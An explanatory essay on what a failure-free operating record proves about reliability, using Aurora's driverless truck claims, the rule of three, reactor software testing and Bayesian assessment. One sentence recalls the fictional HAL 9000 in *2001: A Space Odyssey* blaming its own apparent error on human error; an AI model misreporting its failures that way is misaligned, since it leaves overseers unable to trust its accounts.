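# Whether a perfect operating record shows that an AI system is reliable, and how to audit the claim

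## What a claim of a perfect record says and what it leaves out

A clean record is a period of operation in which nobody recorded a failure of a stated kind. Makers and operators of automated systems often publish such records, usually calling them "perfect", for example a number of miles without a crash or flights without a loss. Customers, insurers and regulators then take the record as evidence that the system will continue to work reliably. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the system has operated and how the operator decided what to count.

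Aurora Innovation makes the Aurora Driver, a self-driving system for heavy trucks on American highways. In the company's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), dated February 11, chief executive Chris Urmson wrote that the system had passed 250,000 driverless miles in January while keeping a "perfect driverless safety record with zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". The total had reached nearly 440,000 miles by the end of June, according to Aurora's July press release (2026) on its second generation of trucks.

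Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) used the same phrase at 100,000 miles. Its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), with the total past 370,000, still reported zero attributed collisions but no longer paired that figure with the word "perfect". In its announcement of second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) wrote of a "strong safety record", again with zero attributed collisions. The softer wording may not mean anything. Other people's retellings have made the claim stronger. An item on the investor site Rallies, *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles, Eyes 200 Trucks*, says the trucks covered the first 250,000 miles "without any incidents", which is a much broader claim than Aurora made.

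### What Aurora counts

Aurora's claim is about collisions. Its record would stay perfect if a truck drifted out of its lane, braked hard for a shadow, or stopped on the shoulder to wait for help, as long as the truck hit nothing.

Not every collision would break the record, because Aurora counts only those attributed to the Aurora Driver. This is reasonable because a truck stopped at a red light can do little about a car that hits it from behind, so a count of all collisions would partly measure other people's driving. But the rule can also exclude crashes that a defect in the driving system helped to cause. If the software brakes sharply for no reason and a following car hits the trailer, the blame will often go to the driver who was following too closely, and the count could stay at zero. A crash that investigators traced to the truck's own brakes might also be excluded, since the claim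 refers to the driving system and not the whole vehicle. Aurora does not define "attributed" alongside the claim or name an outside judge, so the company apparently decides for itself which collisions to attribute to its system.

"Driverless" also needs care. Transport Topics reported in *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) that a couple of weeks after the commercial debut in May 2025, the truck maker PACCAR asked for observers back in the cabs. In its letters of February and May 2026, Aurora said the next fleet of trucks would make it possible to operate without a "partner-requested observer". This implies that the observers stayed until that fleet arrived. If they did, at least 95% of the later total of 440,000 miles were driven with an observer aboard, since Aurora (2025) put the total at just over 20,000 at the end of June 2025.

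Miles with an observer aboard are still driverless, as Aurora claims, if no observer ever touched the controls. An outsider would want to know whether any did, and how Aurora counted those trips. Aurora could record an intervention that prevents a crash as a system failure, or it could reclassify the trip as supervised and remove its miles from the record.

Supervised trips make up most of Aurora's operation. By the end of January 2026, the company had driven more than 4.5 million commercial miles, compared with 250,000 driverless miles, so the perfect record covers roughly one mile in eighteen. Leaving out the supervised miles is defensible, because a human driver who takes over in time would make the software look better than it is. But those miles still provide more evidence about faults, since each takeover is a chance to work out what the truck would have done on its own.

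Then there is the pooling. The 440,000 miles are a sum over conditions that kept changing:

- In summer 2025 Aurora had three driverless trucks and was just beginning to run them at night between Dallas and Houston.
- In October it opened a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso.
- The software release that Aurora described in February 2026 added rain, fog and heavy wind, along with routes on to Phoenix.
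- In May the company was preparing another release, for more severe rain and for complex construction zones.

Bad weather constrained driverless operation in Texas roughly 40% of the time during 2025, so the miles up to January must come largely from fair weather. The total is not broken down by weather, route or software version. Combining all the miles matters because a fault introduced in the latest release could have appeared only in the miles driven since that release, and a fault that needs heavy rain could have appeared only in the miles driven in heavy rain. The February letter's sentence on the perfect record also claims 100% on-time performance, which is hard to reconcile with the weather constraints unless Aurora counts only the loads it chose to send, or sent the others with human drivers.

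### Faults, failures and exposure

Engineers separate several things that everyday talk about reliability runs together. The examples below use an invented defect, except for the mileage.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect in a system, whether or not it has yet caused anything to go wrong | The software mistakes a stopped trailer for spray when rain is heavy. |
| Failure | An event in which the system does not do what its operator requires of it | One wet night, a truck does not slow down for a stopped trailer. |
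| Latent fault | A fault that has not yet met the conditions that would turn it into a failure | The same defect sits in a fleet that has driven only in dry weather. |
| Reliability | The probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions | A truck has a 99.9% chance of completing a dry night run from Dallas to Houston without a failure. |
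| Exposure | The amount of operation behind a record, in hours, miles, flights or uses | Aurora's trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. |
| Operational profile | The mix of situations a system meets in use, and how often it meets each | A fleet spends one mile in fifty in heavy rain and one in ten in construction zones. |

Software does not wear out. The trailer defect is in every truck from the day of the release, and whether it causes a failure depends on what the trucks encounter on the road. Reliability can therefore drop without any change to the code. If the operator sends the dry-weather fleet out in the rain, its operational profile changes, and a system with a perfect record can begin to fail.

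### From an event to a published zero

A fault in a truck adds to the number in a shareholder letter only if a situation triggers it, harm follows, and the event is noticed, classified as one that counts, and published. If the sequence breaks every time, an unreliable system has the same record of zero as a system without faults.

The situation that would trigger a failure may not have come up yet. The system may not have operated enough to encounter a rare situation, or the operator may have kept the system away from it. A company that has not yet validated its trucks for rain is right to keep them out of it, but its record then contains no information about how they perform in rain, and the total amount of driving does not show that gap.

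When the trigger does occur, the failure may do no harm. A truck that drifts across a lane line at three in the morning will usually drift into an empty lane. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Whether the drift causes a collision often depends on where other cars happen to be, so the number of collisions is partly a matter of luck.

Harm can also go unnoticed. The share of real failures that the recording process catches and counts is its detection sensitivity, which can't be assumed to be 100%. With the observers removed, an empty cab has nobody in it to feel a light scrape. The sensors may have logged the contact, but it becomes a recorded failure only after a person or a program has looked for it. The problem is worse for systems whose failures cause no physical damage. If a program returns a plausible wrong answer, the operator will learn of the failure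 only if somebody checks the answer.

A perfect record can depend on which collisions a company attributes to its own driving system. In October 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta had stopped in its lane to let a pickup pass that was coming the wrong way along a one-way street. The pickup turned, and its trailer struck the stationary car. Waymo reported the crash because a passenger went to the hospital with alleged minor injuries, according to its account in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The hospital trip triggered the filing under a standing order of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regardless of who was to blame. A company that counted only collisions it attributed to its own driving system could leave this crash out in good faith and accurately report zero, even though the federal file accurately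 included it.

Crashes involving the operator's own staff are harder to classify. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla had sent NHTSA four more crash reports, one of them for a crash formally classified as a remote operator collision. Someone assessing only the driving software could reasonably exclude such a crash, but someone deciding whether to share the road with the service should count it, because the remote operator is part of that service. If every apparent error is attributed to people, the system's record will be perfect however it performs. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 tells an interviewer that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake, and when one of its own predictions later looks wrong, it attributes the discrepancy to human error.

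The last step is publication, which is selective even when everyone is honest. A company like Aurora chooses whether to include a safety figure in its shareholder letter, and which one. An operator with two collisions attributed to its system has little reason to advertise them there, so published records come disproportionately from fleets that were good or lucky.

A perfect record can omit many failures. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fault makes a fleet fail an average of once every 10,000 miles, or about 44 times in 440,000 miles. If one failure in twenty ends in a collision, the fleet should expect about 2.2 collisions. If staff notice 90% of collisions and attribute half of those to the driving system, the expected number on record is about one. If the events are independent, a fleet then has about a 37% chance of recording none, so three or four out of ten such fleets could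 truthfully report a perfect record after about 44 failures each.

### True, complete and predictive

People who argue about a clean record are often arguing about different things, and it helps to keep three questions apart.

A perfect record is *true* if it meets the claim's own terms. Aurora's is true if its trucks covered the stated distance without a collision that the company's criteria, properly applied, would attribute to the Aurora Driver. An auditor needs the criteria and a list of every collision to settle this. Outsiders can partly check the claim using the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The wording of the claim gives no reason to think it false.

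A *complete* record would also include the collisions Aurora attributed to others, near misses, any interventions by observers and takeovers on supervised trips, and it would split the miles by weather and software version. A company can truthfully report zero collisions attributed to its system while having recorded many of these other events, and an engineer would learn far more about the remaining faults from those events than from the zero.

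Customers and regulators mostly want to know whether the record predicts future operation, and even a true and complete record may not settle that. Zero collisions in a given distance is compatible with a range of underlying collision rates. The operation is also changing. The trucks Aurora launched in July 2026 are a different make with a new hardware kit, and they run without a person behind the wheel. Aurora also expects most of its 2026 revenue to come from trips between customers' own facilities, which means more surface streets and freight yards than the early runs between terminals. PACCAR has not treated the record as enough. Its chief executive, Preston Feight, told analysts in late July that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, though it may have reasons unrelated to how well the Aurora Driver drives.

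Aurora also wants to expand to more than 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026. The trucks it runs for the carrier Werner were already averaging over 4,000 miles a week each in the spring. At that rate, 200 trucks would cover 800,000 miles a week, nearly twice the total distance in Aurora's record through the end of June.

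## What probability theory allows to be inferred from a run without failures

A long run without failures can make a high failure rate implausible, because a system that fails often would rarely complete such a run, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. A short calculation quantifies this, and most of the difficulty lies in the conditions the calculation depends on.

### The rule of three

Suppose a truck has the same small probability p of a counted collision in every mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. The truck gets through one mile without a collision with probability 1 − p, and through n miles with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run of n miles would have only a 5% chance of happening:

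(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Aurora's 440,000 miles, it gives an upper bound of 6.8 counted collisions per million miles, or one in about 147,000 miles.

The bound means that if the true rate were higher than 6.8, a record as clean as Aurora's would occur less than one time in twenty. Concluding that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 6.8 would require further assumptions. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, which could be far lower.

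The 95% confidence level is a convention. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6 and Aurora's bound rises to 10.5 per million miles. At 50% it becomes 0.69 and the bound falls to 1.6. Kalra and Paddock report in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. Anyone who publishes a bound should therefore publish the confidence level with it.

### Trucks compared with human drivers

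Kalra and Paddock put the American crash rate for 2013 at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or 1.9 per million. That rate covers every kind of motor vehicle, from motorcycles to buses. It would be fairer to compare Aurora with heavy trucks on the same highways in similar weather, and their crash rate could well be different.

The national figure includes crashes regardless of fault, while Aurora counts only collisions attributed to its own system. The two counts are still roughly comparable in this respect, because the national figure counts each crash once, however many vehicles were in it. If every crash had exactly one driver at fault, the rate of at-fault crashes per mile driven would equal the overall crash rate, so 1.9 is roughly the right figure to compare with a count of attributed collisions. Underreporting is a bigger problem, because many minor crashes never reach the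 police. Allowing for those doubles Kalra and Paddock's figure to 3.8 per million miles.

Aurora's upper bound of 6.8 is above both figures, so the record does not show that its trucks crash less often than people do. It doesn't show that they crash more often either. Average human drivers would have 0.84 reported crashes in 440,000 miles on average, and a 43% chance of having none. With unreported crashes included, the chance is still 19%.

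More driving would settle this fairly soon. To bring the bound down to 1.9 per million miles, a fleet needs about 1.6 million miles without a crash, and the 200 trucks Aurora hopes to have on the road would drive that far in two weeks. The test is hard to pass, though. A fleet exactly as good as the human average would be expected to have three crashes in that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet that crashed a tenth as often would pass about three times in four.

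Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so testing a fleet's death rate takes far more miles. Human drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The blog Driverless Future sensibly objects that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, but its correction only raises the requirement to 291 million miles.

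Those figures apply only to a perfect run. An automated fleet will eventually kill someone, and Kalra and Paddock also calculate how many miles it would take to measure its death rate. If that rate is close to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists, would take 11 billion miles.

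In December 2025, on a mailing list for safety engineers, the software researcher Derek Jones called the resulting figure of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that a fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would need 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, pointed out in reply that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a vehicle is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers, which is a different question from whether a vehicle already there has turned out to be safe. Jones's arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size would expose the public to the risk while it collected the evidence.

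### The test of a reactor protection system

The rule works much better for a system that rarely has to act and that engineers can test quickly. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe software that shuts down a British nuclear reactor when its sensors show trouble. The design target was a probability of failure below 1 in 1,000 each time the reactor needed to be shut down. The target was modest because the plant had other safeguards, notably a simple secondary system that used no software.

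The utility offered to show statistically, separately from the licensing process, that the software met the target. Its simulator could generate demands, which are sequences of sensor readings that call for a shutdown. The utility and the regulator accepted that these demands were statistically representative of real ones, and that testers could correctly tell whether the software had responded properly to each one. The plan was to run 5,000 demands and see no failures.

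The number comes from the same equation, with 99% confidence in place of 95%. Setting (1 − 0.001)^n = 0.01 gives n = 4,603. If the software failed on average once in every 1,000 demands, it would have a 1% chance of handling 4,603 demands without a failure.

If the software fails partway through the test, the regulator will insist on a repair, and the utility might then propose running the same test again from zero. Restarting ignores the evidence from the failure, even though it seems strict because the repaired software gets no credit for earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright observe that a system put through the same test often enough will eventually pass, even if nobody repairs it. The same caution applies to any operator who restarts the count after each failure and advertises the latest run.

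Their alternative keeps the failure in the count. With one failure, the total number of demands needed rises from about 4,600 to about 6,635:

- If the failure comes on the very first demand, the repaired software must get through another 6,634 without a failure.
- If it comes on the 1,000th, another 5,635 are needed.
- If it comes on the 4,602nd, at the very end of the original test, 2,033 are enough.

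One failure weakens the evidence without destroying it, and a long record with one honestly reported failure can support a tighter upper bound on the failure rate than a short perfect record can. These figures don't account for any new fault the repair may have introduced, as Littlewood and Wright acknowledge.

They also warn against treating software that has passed the test as if its failure probability were 1 in 1,000. The test leaves a 1% chance that the true probability is higher, and does not limit how much higher it might be.

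### The chance of another run as long

An operator may care less about the failure rate than about the chance of getting through the next month without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate this chance with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief from evidence. The prior, or starting belief, assigns a weight to every possible failure rate λ. A system with rate λ runs for t hours without a failure with probability e^(−λt). Multiplying the prior by this probability, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the updated belief.

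The simplest choice is a flat prior, which gives every rate the same weight. The updated belief about λ then has the density t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving a further s hours is e^(−λs) for a given rate, and averaging that over all possible rates gives

∫ t·e^(−λt)·e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s), with the integral running from zero to infinity.

When s equals t, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, a 91% chance of lasting another 100, and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. If we knew only their record, we would give Aurora's trucks a 35% chance of completing the first week of a 200-truck fleet, or 800,000 miles, without a counted collision.

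The flat prior gives as much weight to a rate between one and two failures per hour as to a rate between zero and one, and continues like that without limit. This is very pessimistic about a product that competent people have spent years building, and Littlewood and Strigini call the prior "rather unrealistic". They use it partly because another common way to represent ignorance, with weights proportional to 1/λ, doesn't work when no failures have been observed. The probabilities then don't add up to one, and the method gives no prediction.

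Under the flat prior, the updated probability that the failure rate is below roughly 3/t is 95%, so the rule of three can be read as a probability statement about the failure rate. Many readers wrongly read it that way without assuming any prior.

A more favourable prior gives a more favourable answer, but that answer may then depend mostly on the prior rather than on the test. Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing without failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must already put that chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raise it by four percentage points.

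### One failure in a billion hours

In civil aviation, the usual target for a single piece of equipment is fewer than one catastrophic failure per 10^9 hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of 10^-9 failures per hour would take about 3 × 10^9 hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met that target would fail on average once in 10^10 hours, so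 a single test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units the average wait would be 114 years, but test units are so expensive that engineers can rarely afford more than ten.

Developers improve software by repairing the faults they find. Butler and Finelli projected this improvement forward using data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Assuming that every later repair would reduce the failure rate by the same proportion, they calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

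Faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Those that remain rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli argue that developers can't get around this problem by running several independently written programs side by side and voting on their outputs, because showing that the programs fail independently would itself take too much testing.

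By their calculations, testing can still be practical when a tester can supply inputs much faster than the real world does, because the testing required depends on the number of inputs. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can run and check each one in a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days of testing. A flight control computer already receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

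### When the assumptions fail

All of these numbers depend on four assumptions: the trials are independent and have a constant probability of failure, the operational profile does not change, the system version does not change, and the records include every failure.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, dispute the assumption of independence with the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours of perfect operation by 28 February 2020, and a failure the next day. The problem is worse for a fleet than for a single machine. On one machine, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure in about 11,700 hours, which is correct because the program actually fails about once in 35,000 hours. If 1,000 machines run the same program over the same four years, they accumulate 35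 million hours without a failure, and the bound falls to one failure in 11.7 million hours. But each machine still fails about once in 35,000 hours, and all of them on the same day, so the bound is too low by a factor of about 300.

Running more machines increases the evidence in proportion to the hours of operation only if the machines meet different situations. Trucks that drive the same highway on the same dry nights are not fully independent tests. Many short runs also cannot replace a long one. Daniels and Tudor note that a million copies running for an hour each give no assurance that any of them would last two hours. A program may fail only after it slowly fills its memory or counts up to a number it cannot store, and this failure would never appear in a fleet whose computers are restarted every morning.

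Software that keeps a memory of earlier events is hard to divide into trials. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, considers a client who wants to use an operating system for a function that may fail at most once in 10^7 hours. The client has logs of about 10^8 failure-free hours, which is more than enough by the formula. But the operating system's behavior can depend on everything that has happened since start-up, so a single trial has to be a whole session from start-up to shutdown. Hardly any two sessions are alike, and the client cannot show that future sessions will resemble past ones. Ladkin concludes that such a statistical demonstration looks close to infeasible. A reactor protection system avoids the problem if it returns to the same initial state after each demand.

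The operational profile can change without anyone recognising it. Ladkin gives the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. The combination never occurs in the maker's records, but if it occasionally occurs at a new customer's site, the software fails there despite its long clean history. In another of his cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

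An auditor who knows which conditions matter can easily recalculate the upper bound for each one. If a share f of the exposure took place in some condition, the bound for that condition is 3/(f·n). Suppose one in fifty of Aurora's 440,000 miles, or 8,800 miles, had been in heavy rain. The bound for heavy rain would then be 340 collisions per million miles, fifty times the overall figure. If none of the miles had been in heavy rain, there would be no bound for that condition.

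The assumption that the software stays unchanged is perhaps the least realistic one for a modern fleet. In the mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's report, Koopman (2025), also in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, listed software updates first among the threats to such calculations, because each update "potentially invalidates previous experience". Taken strictly, this means that the mileage count restarts at zero after every release. For example, if Aurora had released new software at 370,000 miles, only about 70,000 of its 440,000 miles would count, and the bound would be 43 per million miles. The record to the end of June also includes no miles from the trucks that Aurora launched in July 2026.

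Restarting the mileage count from zero after every update is usually too harsh. Rewording a dashboard message gives little reason to doubt the brakes, and most updates are meant to improve the system. Daniels and Tudor would let an operator keep the earlier data if it can justify why the update does not affect that data. The operator has to base that justification on an analysis of the update, not on the mileage.

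### Failures that nobody recorded

Ladkin requires perfect detection: every real failure must be in the record, including any that another failure has masked. Few operators could show this. If the detection sensitivity is known, however, there is a simple correction. Suppose the system fails with probability p per mile and the recording process catches each failure with probability d, independently of the others. Recorded failures then occur with probability d·p per mile. A run of n miles with nothing recorded puts an upper bound on this product:

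d·p ≤ 3/n, and therefore p ≤ 3/(d·n)

If half of all failures go unrecorded, the upper bound doubles. If the process would never catch a certain kind of failure, d is zero for that kind and the record gives no upper bound on its rate, however many miles it covers.

The value of d depends on which rate one wants to bound. In the invented fleet of the previous section, staff noticed 90% of collisions and attributed half of those to the driving system. For all collisions, d is therefore 0.45, and the bound after 440,000 miles is 15 per million miles instead of 6.8. For all failures of the system, of which only one in twenty ended in a collision, d is 0.0225 and the bound is about 300 per million miles. The fleet's actual failure rate was 100 per million miles, which is below this last bound and so consistent with its perfect record.

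In practice nobody knows d exactly, and the person keeping the record has a reason to believe it is high. A cautious auditor would use the lowest value that is plausible given the evidence about the recording process.

### Which targets a clean record can demonstrate

Daniels and Tudor conclude that treating software failures as independent trials is "fundamentally flawed" except in special cases, such as a simple interlock with no memory. They point instead to the safety record of airliners whose software was developed under strict rules, and to mathematical proof that programs meet their specifications. Strigini agrees that the assumptions are normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful as a best case that counts every mile in full. If a claim requires more failure-free operation than the operator has recorded even in this best case, it is overoptimistic whether or not the assumptions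 hold.

This seems right, and it makes the formula more useful for rejecting claims than for establishing them. If a claim of one failure in 10^9 hours is based on a million hours of operation, an auditor can reject it without looking at the software. To accept a claim based on a clean record, the auditor has to check each assumption.

That is sometimes possible for modest targets. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists how much failure-free operation is needed for each safety level in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. For functions that act on demand, 95% confidence requires 30 failure-free demands at the lowest level and 30,000 at the highest. Functions that run continuously need 300,000 to 300 million failure-free hours. The table compares some of these targets with the road and aviation figures,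 assuming for the road the fleet of 200 trucks that Aurora hopes to have.

| Target | Clean exposure needed at 95% confidence | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands (reactor shutdown) | 3,000 demands | Depends on the speed of the simulator |
| 1.9 reported crashes per million miles | 1.6 million miles | 2 weeks with 200 trucks |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 5 weeks with 200 trucks |
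| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 6.6 years with 200 trucks |
| 1 failure in 10^8 hours (highest level in IEC 61508) | 300 million hours | 34 years with 1,000 machines |
| 1 failure in 10^9 hours (aviation) | 3 billion hours | 340 years with 1,000 machines |

As a rough rule, a run without failures can support a bound on the failure rate only if a single version of the system can accumulate the exposure needed, in conditions like those of its later use, before its makers replace it. A thousand machines that run all year accumulate about 8.8 million hours, which, without a failure, is enough for a bound of one failure in 2.9 million hours. Few versions of a truck's software will stay in use for the 6.6 years needed for the target on deaths.

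When a safety target is stricter than a failure-free run can support, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system to rely less on the software. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, whatever its record. A plant that needed a lower probability had to get it from separate protection, such as the simple secondary system backing up the reactor software that Littlewood and Wright describe.

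## Combining a clean record with other knowledge of the system

An assessor usually knows more about a system than how long it has run without a failure. Its developers may have proved that parts of the program are correct, or the same team may have built a dozen similar systems that never failed. The upper bounds in the previous section don't include this knowledge. An assessor can use Bayes' theorem to combine it with the operating record, which can support claims that neither could support alone.

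### The probability of perfection

A program without faults will never fail. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, call an assessor's probability that a program has no faults the "probability of perfection". Only faults relevant to the claim count, so if the claim is about collisions, a driving program with a misspelt menu can still be perfect.

Call this probability π, and suppose that a faulty system would fail with probability p at each use, independently of earlier uses. A clean run of n uses can come about in two ways. The system may be perfect, which has probability π and makes a clean run certain, or it may be faulty and get through by luck, which has probability (1 − π)(1 − p)^n. After a clean run, the probability that the system is perfect is therefore

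π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − p)^n)

The table starts from even odds, π = 0.5.

| Clean uses | Probability of perfection if a faulty system fails once in 1,000 uses | Probability of perfection if a faulty system fails once in 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 4,603 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 1 | 0.73 |

A clean run of 4,603 uses, the length of the reactor test described earlier, is nearly conclusive evidence against a fault that shows up once in 1,000 uses but almost no evidence against one that shows up once in a million, because a system with that fault would very probably have passed too.

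The evidence for π has to come from outside the operating record. An assessor who thinks a system is probably perfect because it has never failed, and then enters the same record into the formula, counts that evidence twice.

A probability of perfection is most useful for systems with long lives, because the chance of never failing is at least that high over any period. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a critical system in a million cars, each of which makes 300 trips a year for ten years, or three billion trips in total. Even if the system failed only once in a billion trips, the chance that no car ever had a failure would be just 5%. If an assessor could justify a 90% probability of perfection, that chance would be at least 90%. No feasible amount of testing could show this from the failure rate alone.

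Few programs deserve such a high probability. Bertolino and Strigini think it plausible for a very simple program that developers have checked exhaustively, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. It is also plausible when the claim covers only one kind of failure, which a formal proof excludes. They consider the chance negligible for large products such as telephone exchanges and word processors.

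### Conservative Bayesian inference

The formula needs a value for p, which nobody knows. A standard Bayesian analysis would use a complete prior instead. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) doubt that experts can supply one. People judge probabilities well when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. An expert in critical software sees comparatively few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

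Conservative Bayesian inference asks the expert for less:

1. State only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, for example a 50% probability of perfection.
2. Consider every prior that fits those beliefs.
3. Work out what each of these priors would imply after the observed record.
4. Report the worst answer.

Suppose that the assessor can justify a 50% probability of perfection and nothing else, and that the system has just completed 1,000 uses without a failure. How likely is it to complete another 1,000? Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst prior puts all of the remaining 50% on a single failure probability q. The search through infinitely many priors then comes down to trying different values of q in

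(π + (1 − π)(1 − q)^2000) / (π + (1 − π)(1 − q)^1000)

| Failure probability q if the system is faulty | Probability of perfection after 1,000 clean uses | Chance of another 1,000 clean uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 0.999 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.73 | 83.0% |
| 1 in 1,135 | 0.71 | 82.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.52 | 95.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.50 | 99.5% |

If q is high, the clean run practically rules out a faulty system. If q is very low, the system may well be faulty, but the fault probably won't show up in the next 1,000 uses either. The worst case is in between, at about one failure in 1,135 uses, where the chance of another 1,000 clean uses is 83%. Starting from a 90% probability of perfection, the worst-case chance is 97%. Both are far better than the one-half that the flat prior gave in the previous section. The same percentages apply to a year of clean operation followed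 by another year with a fleet of the same size. If the prediction extends much further than the record, the worst-case chance falls back towards π.

The table also shows why it's risky to guess at a pessimistic prior. Assuming that a faulty system would fail once in 100 uses makes the clean run look like near-proof of perfection, even though the assumption seems cautious. The worst prior also depends on the question, so an assessor cannot use the prior that is worst for the next 1,000 uses to get a cautious probability of perfection.

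An unjustified prior can cut the number of clean demands required by a factor of about ten. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) found that under the flat prior, 4,602 clean demands give a 99% chance of handling the next 46. They then kept only the weights that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure probability: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior with those weights requires 46,861 clean demands for the same 99% chance. Across the other ranges and predictions they tried, the requirement was between about 39,000 and 52,000. The difference comes entirely from the smooth shape of the flat prior within each range, and an assessor would seldom have evidence for that shape.

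When a system is surely imperfect, an assessor can use the chance that it meets a demanding target instead of the chance that it is perfect. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider a driverless car designed to have a hundredth of the human fatality rate. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets this target needs 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% confident beforehand needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior knowledge, requires 275 million.

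These figures assume the worst case, in which a car that misses the target is only just worse than a human driver. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so an assessor who starts at 90% needs the clean miles to multiply the odds by only 2.1 to reach 95%. An assessor who starts at 10% needs them to multiply the odds by 171. However many clean miles the car drives, this prior cannot support a claim stricter than the target, because the assessor has stated no belief about any better performance.

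### When a clean run lowers confidence

In the cases so far, a longer clean record has always raised confidence. This can change if the assessor allows even a small chance that the outcomes are not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the worst-case confidence then rises with the length of a clean run, peaks, and eventually falls to zero.

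In the extreme case of dependence, a system either passes every test or fails every test. Suppose the chance that it fails them all is one in 10,000. It then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test series of any length. A system with independent failures and a lower failure probability, one in 100,000 per use, will probably get through 10,000 uses without failing, but it has almost no chance of getting through a million. A clean run of a million uses is therefore much more likely with the all-or-nothing system.

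To put invented numbers on this, suppose an assessor starts with three possibilities:

- The system fails once in 100,000 uses, independently (90%).
- It fails once in 10,000 uses, independently (9%).
- It has a failure probability of one in 10,000, all or nothing (1%).

| Clean uses | Confidence that the failure probability is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 95% |
| 40,000 | 98% |
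| 100,000 | 97% |
| 500,000 | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

If one of the 500,000 uses had failed, the confidence would be almost 100% instead of 38%. That failure would rule out an all-or-nothing system, which cannot produce a failure among successes. One failure in 500,000 uses is also far too few for a system that fails independently once in 10,000 uses.

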